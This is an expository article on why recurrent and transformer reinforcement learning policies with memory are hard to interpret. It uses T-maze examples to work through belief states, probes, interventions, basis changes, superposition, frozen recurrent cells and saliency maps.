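# Why recurrent and transformer reinforcement learning policies are hard to interpret, and what partial-observability tests add

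## What is a policy with memory, and what does it mean to say what information it uses?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the function that uses what it has observed to give its next action, or the probabilities of its actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network. Often one observation leaves out something the agent needs, such as the speed of a ball in a still picture, and engineers then give the network a memory that carries information forward from earlier steps. Training shapes that memory, and its contents are numbers with no labels. A person who wants to know why the agent turned left may have to find out which past observations affected the turn.

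### Full and partial observability

The standard model of the simpler case is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The agent sees the state itself. The state is complete in a precise sense, the Markov property: once one knows the present state and the action, earlier states add nothing to the prediction of the next state or reward. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over an episode. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

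$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

When such a task has discounted rewards and no fixed end, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the agent may also need to know how many remain.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the classic account of what changes when the agent cannot see the state. Its example is a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and the fourth floor may look like the seventh. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the MDP with a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. A robot that chooses each action from only its latest observation must act the same way in every place that looks the same.

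Designers of test environments often create this condition on purpose. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of the game Battleship with the same rules and rewards. In one, the screen shows every earlier hit and miss. In the other, it shows the marker only for the cell under the cursor, so the player has to remember where it has already fired.

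What the agent has to go on is its history, the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step:

$$H_t=(o_1,a_1,o_2,a_2,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$$

The history grows with every step, so an agent needs some way to compress it. In theory the right compression is the belief $b(s)$, the probability of each possible state given the history. Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

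$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state, based on the old probabilities and the effects of the action. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four cells in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. Each move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that moves into an end wall stays put. The agent is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. Cell 2 now has a probability of 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.3, from the chance that the agent started in cell 1. Cell 4 also has 0.3, from the chance that the agent started there and stayed put at the wall. Cell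 1 has about 0.067, from moves that went west instead. The remaining 0.333 is the probability that the agent reached the goal, which the observation rules out. Dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives a belief of (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45) over the four cells. After a second move east with no goal in sight, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736).

The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so no other detail of the past would help the agent predict the state or earn more reward. The agent needs the whole distribution, not just the most probable state, because the distribution also shows how uncertain the agent is. A lost robot, for example, may do best to look for a landmark first.

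Computing a belief in this way requires a correct model of the environment, $T$ and $O$, which a neural network policy usually lacks at the start. Training uses observations and rewards to adjust the network's weights so that the return rises, but this does not guarantee that the network will form a belief. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker noted that such a network may learn to resolve the hidden part of the state only as far as doing so increases reward. He considered this a possible advantage, since the network does not have to learn irrelevant features. It also means that someone trying to interpret the network may not find a complete belief in it, because the network may not have needed one to earn reward.

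### The T-maze

Bakker's paper also contains a test problem that researchers still build on. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a "road sign" shows whether the goal is to the left or the right. It then walks down a corridor, where it can no longer see the sign, and must choose which way to turn at the junction.

In the simplest version the corridor carries the agent forward automatically, so that its only choice is at the junction, at step $T$. The sign says left or right with equal probability. Every corridor cell gives the same observation, and the junction looks the same in every episode. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn 0, the reward scheme in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024). (Bakker's original paid 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one.)

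Take a policy without any memory. At the junction it turns left with some probability $p$, and $p$ cannot depend on the sign, because the junction observation is the same in both cases. Its expected return is

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12$$

whatever $p$ may be. A policy that keeps the sign and follows it gets 1 every time. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, give the same two values for their "passive" T-maze, which they designed to test memory and nothing else.

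Before the first observation in this maze, the belief assigns probability ½ each to left and right. The observed sign is certain under one hypothesis and impossible under the other, so the belief changes to (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each corridor observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the belief then stays the same until the junction. An ideal memory for this task therefore stores one bit, which is set when the sign is observed and kept until the junction.

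Later variants change one feature at a time. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a fully observed version in which the sign stays visible throughout, so a policy without memory can also get every turn right. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) joins many T-mazes end to end, each with its own sign, so the agent must keep the current bit and overwrite the old one.

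### How a network turns the history into an action

The memory model is the part of the network that turns the history into the features from which the policy picks the action. Recurrent memory models do this one step at a time. They carry a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, and update it from the new input $x_t$, which contains the latest observation and usually the previous action:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

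In a plain recurrent network $f$ is a weighted sum with a squashing function around it:

$$h_t=\tanh(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+c)$$

A network whose hidden state is a single number could solve the T-maze. Let the input be +1 for a left sign, −1 for a right sign and 0 afterwards, and let $c$ be 0. If the recurrent weight $U$ is 2, the hidden state settles near +0.96 or −0.96, depending on the sign, and stays there for the rest of the corridor. If $U$ is 0.5, the hidden state shrinks by at least half at every step and is soon too small to show which sign appeared. Training has to find a weight that preserves this information, which is hard over long corridors because the error signal tends to shrink toward zero or grow very large as it travels back through the steps.

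Gated units make it easier to hold a value. Bakker used long short-term memory (LSTM), in which special cells keep their content without decay while learned gates control what enters, what leaves and when the cell resets. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a later and simpler design:

$$z_t=\sigma(W_zx_t+U_zh_{t-1}+c_z)$$
$$r_t=\sigma(W_rx_t+U_rh_{t-1}+c_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t=\tanh\big(W_hx_t+U_h(r_t\odot h_{t-1})+c_h\big)$$
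$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$. The update gate $z_t$ then sets how much of the old state the candidate replaces. In the T-maze, a GRU can store the sign by setting its update gate close to 1 when the sign is in view, then keep the stored bit almost unchanged by setting the gate close to 0 in the corridor.

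A linear recurrent layer, the core of many state-space models, leaves the squashing function out of the update:

$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}A^{t-k}Bx_k$$

assuming that $h_0$ is zero. Non-linear layers come afterwards and act on each step separately. In the basic form $A$ is the same at every step, so the layer forgets at a fixed rate. With a single number $A=0.9$, about half a percent of the sign is left after 50 steps; with $A=0.99$ it is about 61%. The linear recurrent unit (LRU), one of the seven memory models that Wang and colleagues compare, is of this type and has many such numbers side by side, each with its own rate.

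Transformers work differently. They keep a window of past steps and compare them directly. Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical design. The network takes the last $m$ observations, turns each into a vector and adds a learned vector that marks its position in the window. Each layer then computes from every position $i$ a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output of attention at the present step $t$ is a weighted average of the values:

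$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_i\alpha_iv_i$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. A mask stops any position from drawing on later ones. Several such layers follow one another, with ordinary feed-forward layers in between, and the last produces an estimate of the return for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate at the present step.

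A transformer can solve the T-maze if its query at the junction matches the sign's key much better than the other keys. If the window holds 50 steps and the sign's scaled score is 8 higher than each of the others, the sign gets about 98% of the attention weight. If the window is too short to reach back to the sign, the agent receives the same input in both cases and its return is 0.5 again. Some designs ease this limit. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2023), describes Transformer-XL, which passes stored activations from one segment of the sequence to the next.

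Decision Transformers also use attention over past steps, but they learn from recorded trajectories by predicting each action from the history and the return that followed. To run one, a person specifies a desired return, and the network outputs actions it has learned to associate with that return.

### Available, encoded, used

"The policy knows where the goal is" can mean at least three things. Information is *available* if the history contains it. It is *encoded* if someone can decode it from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. It is *used* if changing it changes the action or the action probabilities. Four policies with a recurrent memory show how these meanings differ in the T-maze. The sign is available to all four because each observed it at the first step.

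| Policy | Sign decodable at the junction? | Does swapping the sign change the turn? | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the sign in the corridor and guesses | No | No | 0.5 |
| Stores the sign but always turns left | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Stores the sign and follows it | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Stores the sign and turns the other way | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The second policy is the troublesome one, because anyone who looked only at its hidden state would find the sign there and might conclude that the sign guides the turn. Such a policy needs only a hidden state that stores the sign in one entry and an output layer whose weight on that entry is zero. Return doesn't directly measure use either, since the fourth policy has the worst return of all but uses the sign as fully as the third.

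In a recurrent policy, the sign can affect the action at the junction only through the hidden state. If the policy uses the sign there, the hidden state must encode it, which is possible only if the sign was available. But a sign can be available without being encoded, or encoded without being used.

Ni and colleagues make a related distinction between how much history a policy receives and how much it uses. A policy's context length is the number of recent steps it takes as input. Its memory length is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ steps fully determine its action probabilities. A transformer with a window of $T$ steps has a context length of $T$. Its memory length is 0 if it always turns left and $T$ if it follows the sign.

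Researchers usually test whether a network encodes a quantity by using a probe, a small model trained to predict that quantity from the network's activations. For the T-maze, one could record the hidden state just before the turn in a few thousand episodes, fit a logistic regression to predict the sign from it, and test the regression on new episodes. Accuracy well above 50% means that the sign is encoded, but accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret because the sign may be encoded in a form too complicated for that probe.

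Testing whether a policy uses a piece of information calls for an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input, activation or weight to see how the output changes. One can swap the sign at the first step and run the episode again. One can also keep the sign the same and replace the hidden state just before the junction with one from an episode that had the opposite sign. If the turn flips, whatever made the difference was in the hidden state at that moment. One can also set some of the recurrent weights to zero and see whether the agent still turns correctly. For the second policy in the table, the probe would succeed, but neither swap would change the turn.

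### Why anyone wants to know

The most ordinary reason to ask what information a policy uses is debugging. An agent that fails the T-maze may not have kept the sign in memory, or it may have stored the sign but never learned to use it when choosing which way to turn. Both failures give a return of 0.5. The first calls for a better memory model or a different way of training it, while a larger memory would do little for the second.

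A policy can also succeed in training for a reason that doesn't carry over to new conditions. Suppose that in every training maze the wall at the junction is blue when the goal is on the left and green when it is on the right. A policy that reads the wall colour gets a return of 1 without using the sign. In a new maze with white walls, it does no better than chance. Its training returns would not have revealed this problem, but an experiment that swapped the sign and left the walls unchanged would have.

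People who have to approve or supervise such a system face the same difficulty with more at stake. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) note that training can produce misaligned goals that are hard to identify, and they point to early uses of interpretable RL in healthcare. They also caution that an explanation may not reflect how the decision was made, and they consider the lack of agreed definitions the field's biggest challenge. A supervisor who accepts an unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who has none, because it can lead them to trust a policy that relies on the colour of the walls.

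## Why are recurrent and transformer policies hard for people to read?

A researcher can record every number a policy computes and still not know whether it follows the road sign or the colour of the walls, because it is hard to work out what the numbers represent. This is partly true of every neural network. Memory makes it harder, because the numbers at one step depend on all the steps before. Studying an agent that acts is harder still, because its choices determine what data there is to study.

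### Arbitrary coordinates

A natural way to begin is to take one unit of the hidden state and ask what it responds to. In a linear recurrent policy that question may have no stable answer. Write the policy as

$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t,\qquad \ell_t=Ch_t$$

where $\ell_t$ holds one score per action and the scores determine the action. Take any invertible matrix $M$ and define a new hidden state $g_t=Mh_t$. Multiplying the first equation by $M$, and inserting $M^{-1}M$ (which changes nothing) before each $h$ on the right, gives

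$$g_t=(MAM^{-1})\,g_{t-1}+(MB)\,x_t,\qquad \ell_t=(CM^{-1})\,g_t$$

A network with the weights $MAM^{-1}$, $MB$ and $CM^{-1}$, started from $Mh_0$, therefore produces the same scores as the original at every step of every history. No behavioural test can distinguish the two networks, and they earn the same return.

A memory with two units shows what this does to an interpretation. Let the first unit store the sign $s$ (+1 for left, −1 for right) without loss. Let the second store the colour $c$ of a lamp beside the sign (+1 for red, −1 for green) and lose half its value at each step. The policy turns left if the first unit is positive, so the lamp has no effect on the turn. Now choose $M$ so that the new units are the sum and the difference of the old ones:

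$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad MAM^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad CM^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Just after the agent passes the sign, the new units hold $s+c$ and $s-c$. A left sign with a red lamp gives (2, 0), and a left sign with a green lamp gives (0, 2). Someone studying the first unit would probably call it a detector for "left sign and red lamp", and would conclude from the weights that the two units feed each other. Yet the output is half the sum of the two units, which is $s$, so the lamp still has no effect on the output.

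Changing coordinates preserves some properties. The matrices $A$ and $MAM^{-1}$ have the same eigenvalues, here 1 and 0.5, which set how fast each component of the memory fades. A linear probe does equally well on either network because its weights can absorb $M^{-1}$. We can therefore reliably test whether the hidden state contains the sign and for how long, but which unit holds it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

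*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same algebra to simplify a network. Almost every matrix $A$ equals $P\Lambda P^{-1}$ for some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, possibly with complex entries. Choosing $M=P^{-1}$ gives a memory in which no unit feeds into another. The LRU has this form from the start, and if its units all fade at different rates, the only choices of $M$ that keep this form are those that reorder and rescale the units. Each unit therefore has a definite timescale, though it may still store a mixture of all the inputs.

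Gates and squashing functions reduce the freedom further because they act on each entry separately. Applying $M$ to the vector (1, 1) and then taking tanh gives (0.96, 0), but taking tanh first and then applying $M$ gives (1.52, 0). Because the order matters, adjusting the weights of a tanh network or a GRU cannot compensate for inserting $M$, or for general mixing of the units. It can still compensate for reordering the units or flipping their signs.

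Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, call coordinates of this kind a privileged basis. They contrast it with a transformer's residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output:

$$r^{(l)}=r^{(l-1)}+\text{Attn}^{(l)}+\text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here Attn is the output of the attention step and MLP is the output of the feed-forward layer after it. The two layers take their input from the stream through weight matrices and add their output to it through others, so multiplying every output matrix by $M$ and every input matrix by $M^{-1}$ does not change the computation. Most transformers also rescale the stream by its overall size before each layer. This limits $M$ roughly to rotations, which preserve size, but there are infinitely many rotations. The hidden units inside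 each feed-forward layer do have a privileged basis, because an elementwise function acts on them.

A privileged basis allows single units to be interpretable but doesn't guarantee that they will be. Some channels are interpretable in a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### More features than units

Superposition is one reason a unit with a fixed identity may still lack a single meaning. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A feature is anything the network represents, such as "the sign pointed left".

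Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,0),\qquad f_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}),\qquad f_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$$

We can check for a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activations. When only $f_1$ is present, the three checks give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero identifies the right feature. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both present, the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the signal is weaker but the threshold still works. When all three are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The first unit rises with $f_1$ and falls with either of the others, so a person watching it would see it respond to three unrelated things.

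Barez and colleagues report that researchers have often found units that respond to several unrelated concepts, and that methods based on superposition have recovered millions of features from shared activations. They caution that superposition is still a hypothesis. Units with several meanings can appear even in networks with enough dimensions for every feature, and the recovery methods can produce interpretable features where there is no superposition. Most of this evidence comes from language and image models. It is uncertain how far it applies to an RL policy's memory, because superposition works best when few features are present at once, and a Battleship player has to remember the outcomes of many shots together.

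### The present frame does not explain the action

Whatever explains an image classifier's output must be in the image. The same is true of a policy without memory and its current observation. At the junction of the T-maze, a policy with memory that follows the sign it saw earlier turns left in some episodes and right in others, even though it sees the same thing there each time, so the current observation alone can't explain the turn.

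An explanation of a recurrent or transformer policy has to cover histories, because the policy's actions can depend on past observations and actions. With four possible observations and two actions, a policy without memory can be written as a table with four rows. By the tenth step, there are $8^9\times4$, or about 537 million, possible histories. The same few actions would usually suit most of them, but a policy may also react to parts of the past that are irrelevant to the task.

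Pointing to the few past frames that mattered is enough to explain a policy's decision in the T-maze, but not in a task that Lu and colleagues build from the parity problem. The agent sees a string of zeros and ones, one symbol per step, and at the end must report whether the number of ones was even. Every symbol matters equally, and the effect of changing one depends on all the others. Ranking the frames by importance would give each the same score and leave out the rule that connects them. To understand the decision, a person needs a description of the running state, "even so far" or "odd so far", and how each symbol changes it.

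The form of the memory affects how easily one can trace a past observation. In a linear recurrence, the observation at step $k$ contributes exactly $A^{t-k}Bx_k$ to the hidden state at step $t$. Later non-linear layers combine these terms. A GRU's hidden state can't be split this way because each gate depends on both the previous hidden state and the new input, so the effect of an observation varies with what the network has already stored.

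### Positions that are already mixed

A transformer keeps its past steps in separate positions, which looks like an advantage. In the first layer it is one, since each position holds a single observation. After that layer, every position also contains a weighted mixture of earlier ones. Leaving out the feed-forward layers and the residual connections, two layers of attention compute

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_i\alpha^{(2)}_{ti}\,W\sum_{j\le i}\alpha^{(1)}_{ij}v_j$$

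where $\alpha^{(1)}$ and $\alpha^{(2)}$ are the attention weights of the two layers and $W$ is a weight matrix. The influence of observation $j$ on the output runs through every position $i$ from $j$ onwards.

Suppose that in the T-maze a transformer's first layer copies the sign into the fifth corridor cell with weight 0.9, and that at the junction the second layer puts weight 0.9 on that cell and 0.02 on the sign itself. The sign then reaches the junction through the cell with a combined weight of 0.81, but the second layer's weights alone make the policy appear to base its turn on a blank stretch of corridor. One can still multiply out the weights of two layers by hand, but with more layers, several attention heads in each and non-linear steps between them, the number of routes grows quickly and their effects no longer simply add. Researchers have also tested whether attention weights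 can serve as explanations at all, and they disagree.

### Data that the policy makes for itself

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, listed interpretable RL as one of ten grand challenges for their field. They considered RL harder to interpret than ordinary predictive models because actions have long-term consequences, actions and states depend on each other, and the agent collects its own data. At the time they knew of no general method for deep RL that was transparent and also performed well.

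The dependence shows up in the probability of a recorded episode:

$$\Pr(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_T,a_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(o_t\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\;\pi(a_t\mid H_t)$$

The first factor in the product comes from the environment and the second from the policy, so a correlation in the recordings may come from either. Rudin and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls a diabetic patient's insulin. If such an agent always injected as soon as glucose began to rise, its recordings would contain almost no cases of high glucose, so nobody could learn from them how it would respond to high glucose.

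An agent can also store information in the world, which makes its memory harder to interpret. For example, in a T-maze with a corridor three cells wide, a policy might walk along the left side after a left sign and along the right side after a right one. The sign, the side and the turn would then agree in every recorded episode. A probe on the hidden state before the junction would decode the sign perfectly, even if the hidden state contained only the agent's current position. Swapping the sign at the start would flip the turn whether the policy relied on its hidden state or on the agent's position to carry the information. To separate the two, one could move the agent to the other side halfway along and see which way it turns.

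### Memory that training never shaped

Despite these difficulties, training may still organise the memory around the task, which would let an analyst find task variables in it. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested how much of that organisation a good policy needs by giving the recurrent cells random weights, freezing them, and training only the rest of the agent.

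In this design, a trained linear layer turns the observation into 256 numbers, which enter a GRU or an LRU with 256 units. A small trained layer, the mixer, follows each recurrent layer, and a trained readout produces the action values or probabilities. For tasks with images, a trained convolutional network comes first, and its error signal passes back through the frozen recurrent cells. Freezing cuts the trainable parameters by 70% for the GRU in one version, from 1,119,746 to 331,778, and by 47% for the LRU in the other, from 1,123,589 to 597,253.

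The simplest task resembles the T-maze. The agent sees one bit followed by a run of zeros, then must report that bit. The trained LRU succeeded with all five random seeds at delays up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU up to 256, and both the trained and frozen GRUs up to 128.

The other tests cover 18 settings from POPGym, a set of memory tasks, seven robot-control settings that hide either positions or velocities, and four image-based games from POPGym Arcade. The average returns at the end of training were:

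| Tasks | Seeds | LRU trained | LRU frozen | GRU trained | GRU frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym, 18 settings | 10 | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Robot control, 7 settings | 10 | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| POPGym Arcade, 4 games | 5 | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

An agent without memory averaged about zero on the 18 POPGym settings, so the frozen cells clearly helped. The averages make trained and frozen cells look more alike than they are, because in about six of the settings no recurrent agent clearly beat the one without memory. Those settings could not have shown any harm from freezing. The frozen agents also started with higher learning rates than the trained ones, six times higher on the image games, which may explain some of the differences in either direction.

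Returns fell clearly on some individual tasks, mostly for the GRU. On the hardest version of a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, the GRU's return fell from 1.00 to 0.70. When the agent had to swing a ball into a cup and could observe only velocities, the return fell from 970 to 677, with a standard deviation of 467 across seeds, which suggests that some runs failed outright. When a running robot could observe only positions, the return fell from 900 to 680. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at tasks that required counting or accumulating evidence.

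The explanation comes from reservoir computing, an older approach in which a fixed random network turns a sequence into a rich set of features and only the output layer learns. A random LRU keeps traces of each input that fade at many different rates, and a readout can learn which combination it needs. Freezing the mixers as well lowered the POPGym average from 0.464 to 0.392 with the LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 with the GRU, so training them matters too.

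A match between a hidden unit and a task variable does not prove that the policy uses that unit. In the frozen agents, a unit may respond strongly to the sign because of its random weights, and the readout may ignore it. In a two-unit GRU that Wang and colleagues construct by hand, one unit keeps a fading record of the inputs, while the other stays at 0 or settles near 0.96, depending only on where it started. An analyst could spend a long time studying the second unit, even though it carries no information about the task.

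A probe that decodes the sign from a trained network likewise shows little about what training did to the recurrent weights unless the same probe does worse on a network with random recurrent weights. In a frozen agent, the evidence of what the policy learned lies mainly in the input layer, which determines what enters the memory, and in the mixers and readout, which determine what comes out. But the result does not show that ordinary trained memories are unorganised, because training may produce task-shaped recurrent weights even on the many tasks here where a policy can do without them. The counting failures and the losses on control tasks suggest that some tasks do require such weights.

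### Do recurrent networks or transformers give people more to read?

Lu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that transformers are poorly suited to keeping a running summary, which suggests that a person looking for one is less likely to find it in a transformer's memory. They start from regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. They then build a partially observed task from any such language. The environment's hidden state consists of the machine's state and the current symbol, but the agent observes only the symbol. At the end, the agent earns a reward for correctly accepting or rejecting the string. An agent that can solve every such task can recognise every regular language.

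Lu and colleagues' first theorem concerns the hardest regular languages. For any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows at most polynomially with the length of the string, there is some length at which no limited-precision transformer solves the task. The theorem assumes that circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything that slightly deeper circuits can, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Lu and colleagues know of no existing benchmark with discrete states that falls in this hardest class.

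The second theorem covers parity and does not assume limited precision. In a transformer with ordinary attention, changing one early symbol in a string of length $n$ changes the final output vector by at most a constant divided by $n$. In parity, however, changing one symbol reverses the correct answer. If small changes in the readout's input cause only proportionally small changes in its output, no single transformer can solve parity at every length. The proof does not cover a policy that takes the highest-scoring action, because a tiny change in the scores can reverse that choice. Other researchers have constructed a transformer that recognises parity by choosing the highest-scoring answer.

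The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Lu and colleagues plotted hidden states in two dimensions for strings of length 25. In the parity task, the states of the LSTM and the LRU grouped by the true running state. The transformer's states grouped almost entirely by the current symbol, and the transformer seemed to process the whole string only after the end marker. On eight robot-control tasks with hidden positions or velocities, the LRU averaged a normalised score of 88.2, the LSTM 74.6 and the transformer 39.3, though the LSTM did worse than the transformer on three of the eight. In the T-maze, which needs recall but no running calculation, the transformer and the LRU performed about equally well, and both did far better than the LSTM.

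This suggests where to look in a policy. If a recurrent network tracks a hidden variable, that variable must be somewhere in its hidden state at every step. A transformer may compute the variable only when a decision requires it, so a policy may use a count even if an analyst finds no running count at the middle positions. The theorems limit what a transformer can compute as strings grow, but they imply nothing about readability, since an LSTM may track the state perfectly in an encoding that nobody can interpret.

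Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to describing a readable memory. Bayes' rule is not linear, so it is puzzling that linear memories do well. Their answer begins with the logarithm of the belief. Leaving out the normalisation, it follows

$$w_t=\log\big(T\exp(w_{t-1})\big)+\log e(o_t)$$

where $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities and $e(o_t)$ lists the probability of the observation in each state. Suppose each state leads with certainty to a different next state. Then $T$ only reorders the entries, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and

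$$w_t=Pw_{t-1}+\log e(o_t)$$

with $P$ the reordering. This is a linear recurrence. In a T-maze with a blurred sign that reads correctly 90% of the time, the goal never moves, so $P$ leaves everything in place and the memory adds up evidence. Two glimpses of "left" give a difference of $2\log 9$, or about 4.4, between the two entries, which corresponds to a belief of 0.988 that the goal is on the left.

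When transitions depart from this pattern with a small probability $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues use a memory that gradually forgets:

$$w_t=(1-\delta)Pw_{t-1}+\delta\log e(o_t)$$

If the designer chooses $\delta$ well and the observations can tell the states apart, the chance of naming the wrong state shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The best possible filter has an error of the same order. But if the agent's actions change the state, $P$ has to change with the action. An LRU has a fixed recurrence matrix, so this construction does not directly explain its success in tasks where the agent moves around.

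The constructed memory is very easy to read because it has one unit per environment state, and each unit's value shows how strongly the evidence favours that state. The theorems don't imply that training will produce this memory. By the change of basis above, every such memory has infinitely many equivalents that behave the same way but have no readable units. In a test game with 12 positions on a ring, a standard linear memory trained from scratch needed 256 units to match a trained 12-unit version built on the theory. Both performed worse than the filter that Zhao and colleagues wrote by hand from knowledge of the game.

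The theory suggests looking for two things that do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The first is a linear map from the hidden state to the logarithm of the belief, which may exist even where the belief itself is not a linear function of the hidden state. The second is the set of eigenvalues, which might show how long a policy has learned to remember, because Zhao and colleagues' filters need eigenvalues closer to size 1 in more predictable environments. However, a long timescale in a trained network is evidence about what the network learned only if it differs from the timescale the network started with. The frozen LRU recalled one bit after 256 steps with eigenvalues that came entirely from its random initialisation.

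## Do saliency maps and attention weights show what a policy relies on?

Researchers can use heatmaps to look for the parts of the input that affect a policy's action, instead of interpreting its hidden state. A saliency map colours each region of an image by how much the network's output changes when that region changes. An attention map colours each region, or each past step, by the weight that the network's attention mechanism gives it. Both kinds of map are easy to produce and look at, but they can mislead.

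### Two ways to compute saliency

Gradient saliency starts from one output of the network, such as the score $\ell_a$ of the action it chose. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, also gives the rate at which this score would change if one pixel $x_i$ became slightly brighter. The pixel's saliency is the size of that rate:

$$S_i=\left|\frac{\partial \ell_a}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

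One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, but the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. For example, suppose the sign in a T-maze stays in view, with $x=+1$ for left and $x=-1$ for right, and a policy turns left when its score, $\tanh(5x)$, is positive. At $x=1$ the gradient is about 0.0009, so the sign would hardly appear on the map. Yet switching the sign from left to right takes the score from almost 1 to almost −1 and reverses the turn.

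Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, also objected that the gradient can point towards changes that no real game screen would contain. They instead blurred small regions of the screen, and tried this on agents that play Atari games. In these agents, convolutional layers process the current frame, an LSTM with 256 units carries memory forward, and a last layer gives a score for each action and an estimate of future reward.

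To find the saliency of location $(i,j)$, they make a blurred copy $A(I_t)$ of the current frame $I_t$. A mask $M$, a soft round spot centred on the location, then mixes the copy into the original, so that only the area around $(i,j)$ is blurred:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M)+A(I_t)\odot M$$

They run the network on this altered frame, leave all earlier frames as they were, and compare the new action scores $\ell'_t$ with the old ones:

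$$S(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\lVert \ell_t-\ell'_t\rVert^2$$

Doing this at every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 altered frames for one map.

A region can have a high $S$ without affecting the action. In a game with six actions, blurring a region might raise all six scores by 1. The region's saliency would be 3, but the action probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores because they produced sharper maps.

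Greydanus and colleagues' best evidence for their saliency method comes from agents trained with a known shortcut. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that indicated the expert's most likely action. For control agents, these pixels had random values. The two kinds of agent could not be told apart by their play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with the hint pixels standing out for the agents that could use them. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share choosing the control agent rose from 35.5% without saliency maps to 58.1% with them. So the maps can reveal a shortcut, at least when it is visible in the current frame.

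### What a map of one frame leaves out

At the junction of the ordinary T-maze, the sign is no longer on the screen, so a saliency map of the current frame can't highlight it. The map might highlight the junction walls because they determine when the policy turns, but the hidden state determines which way it turns.

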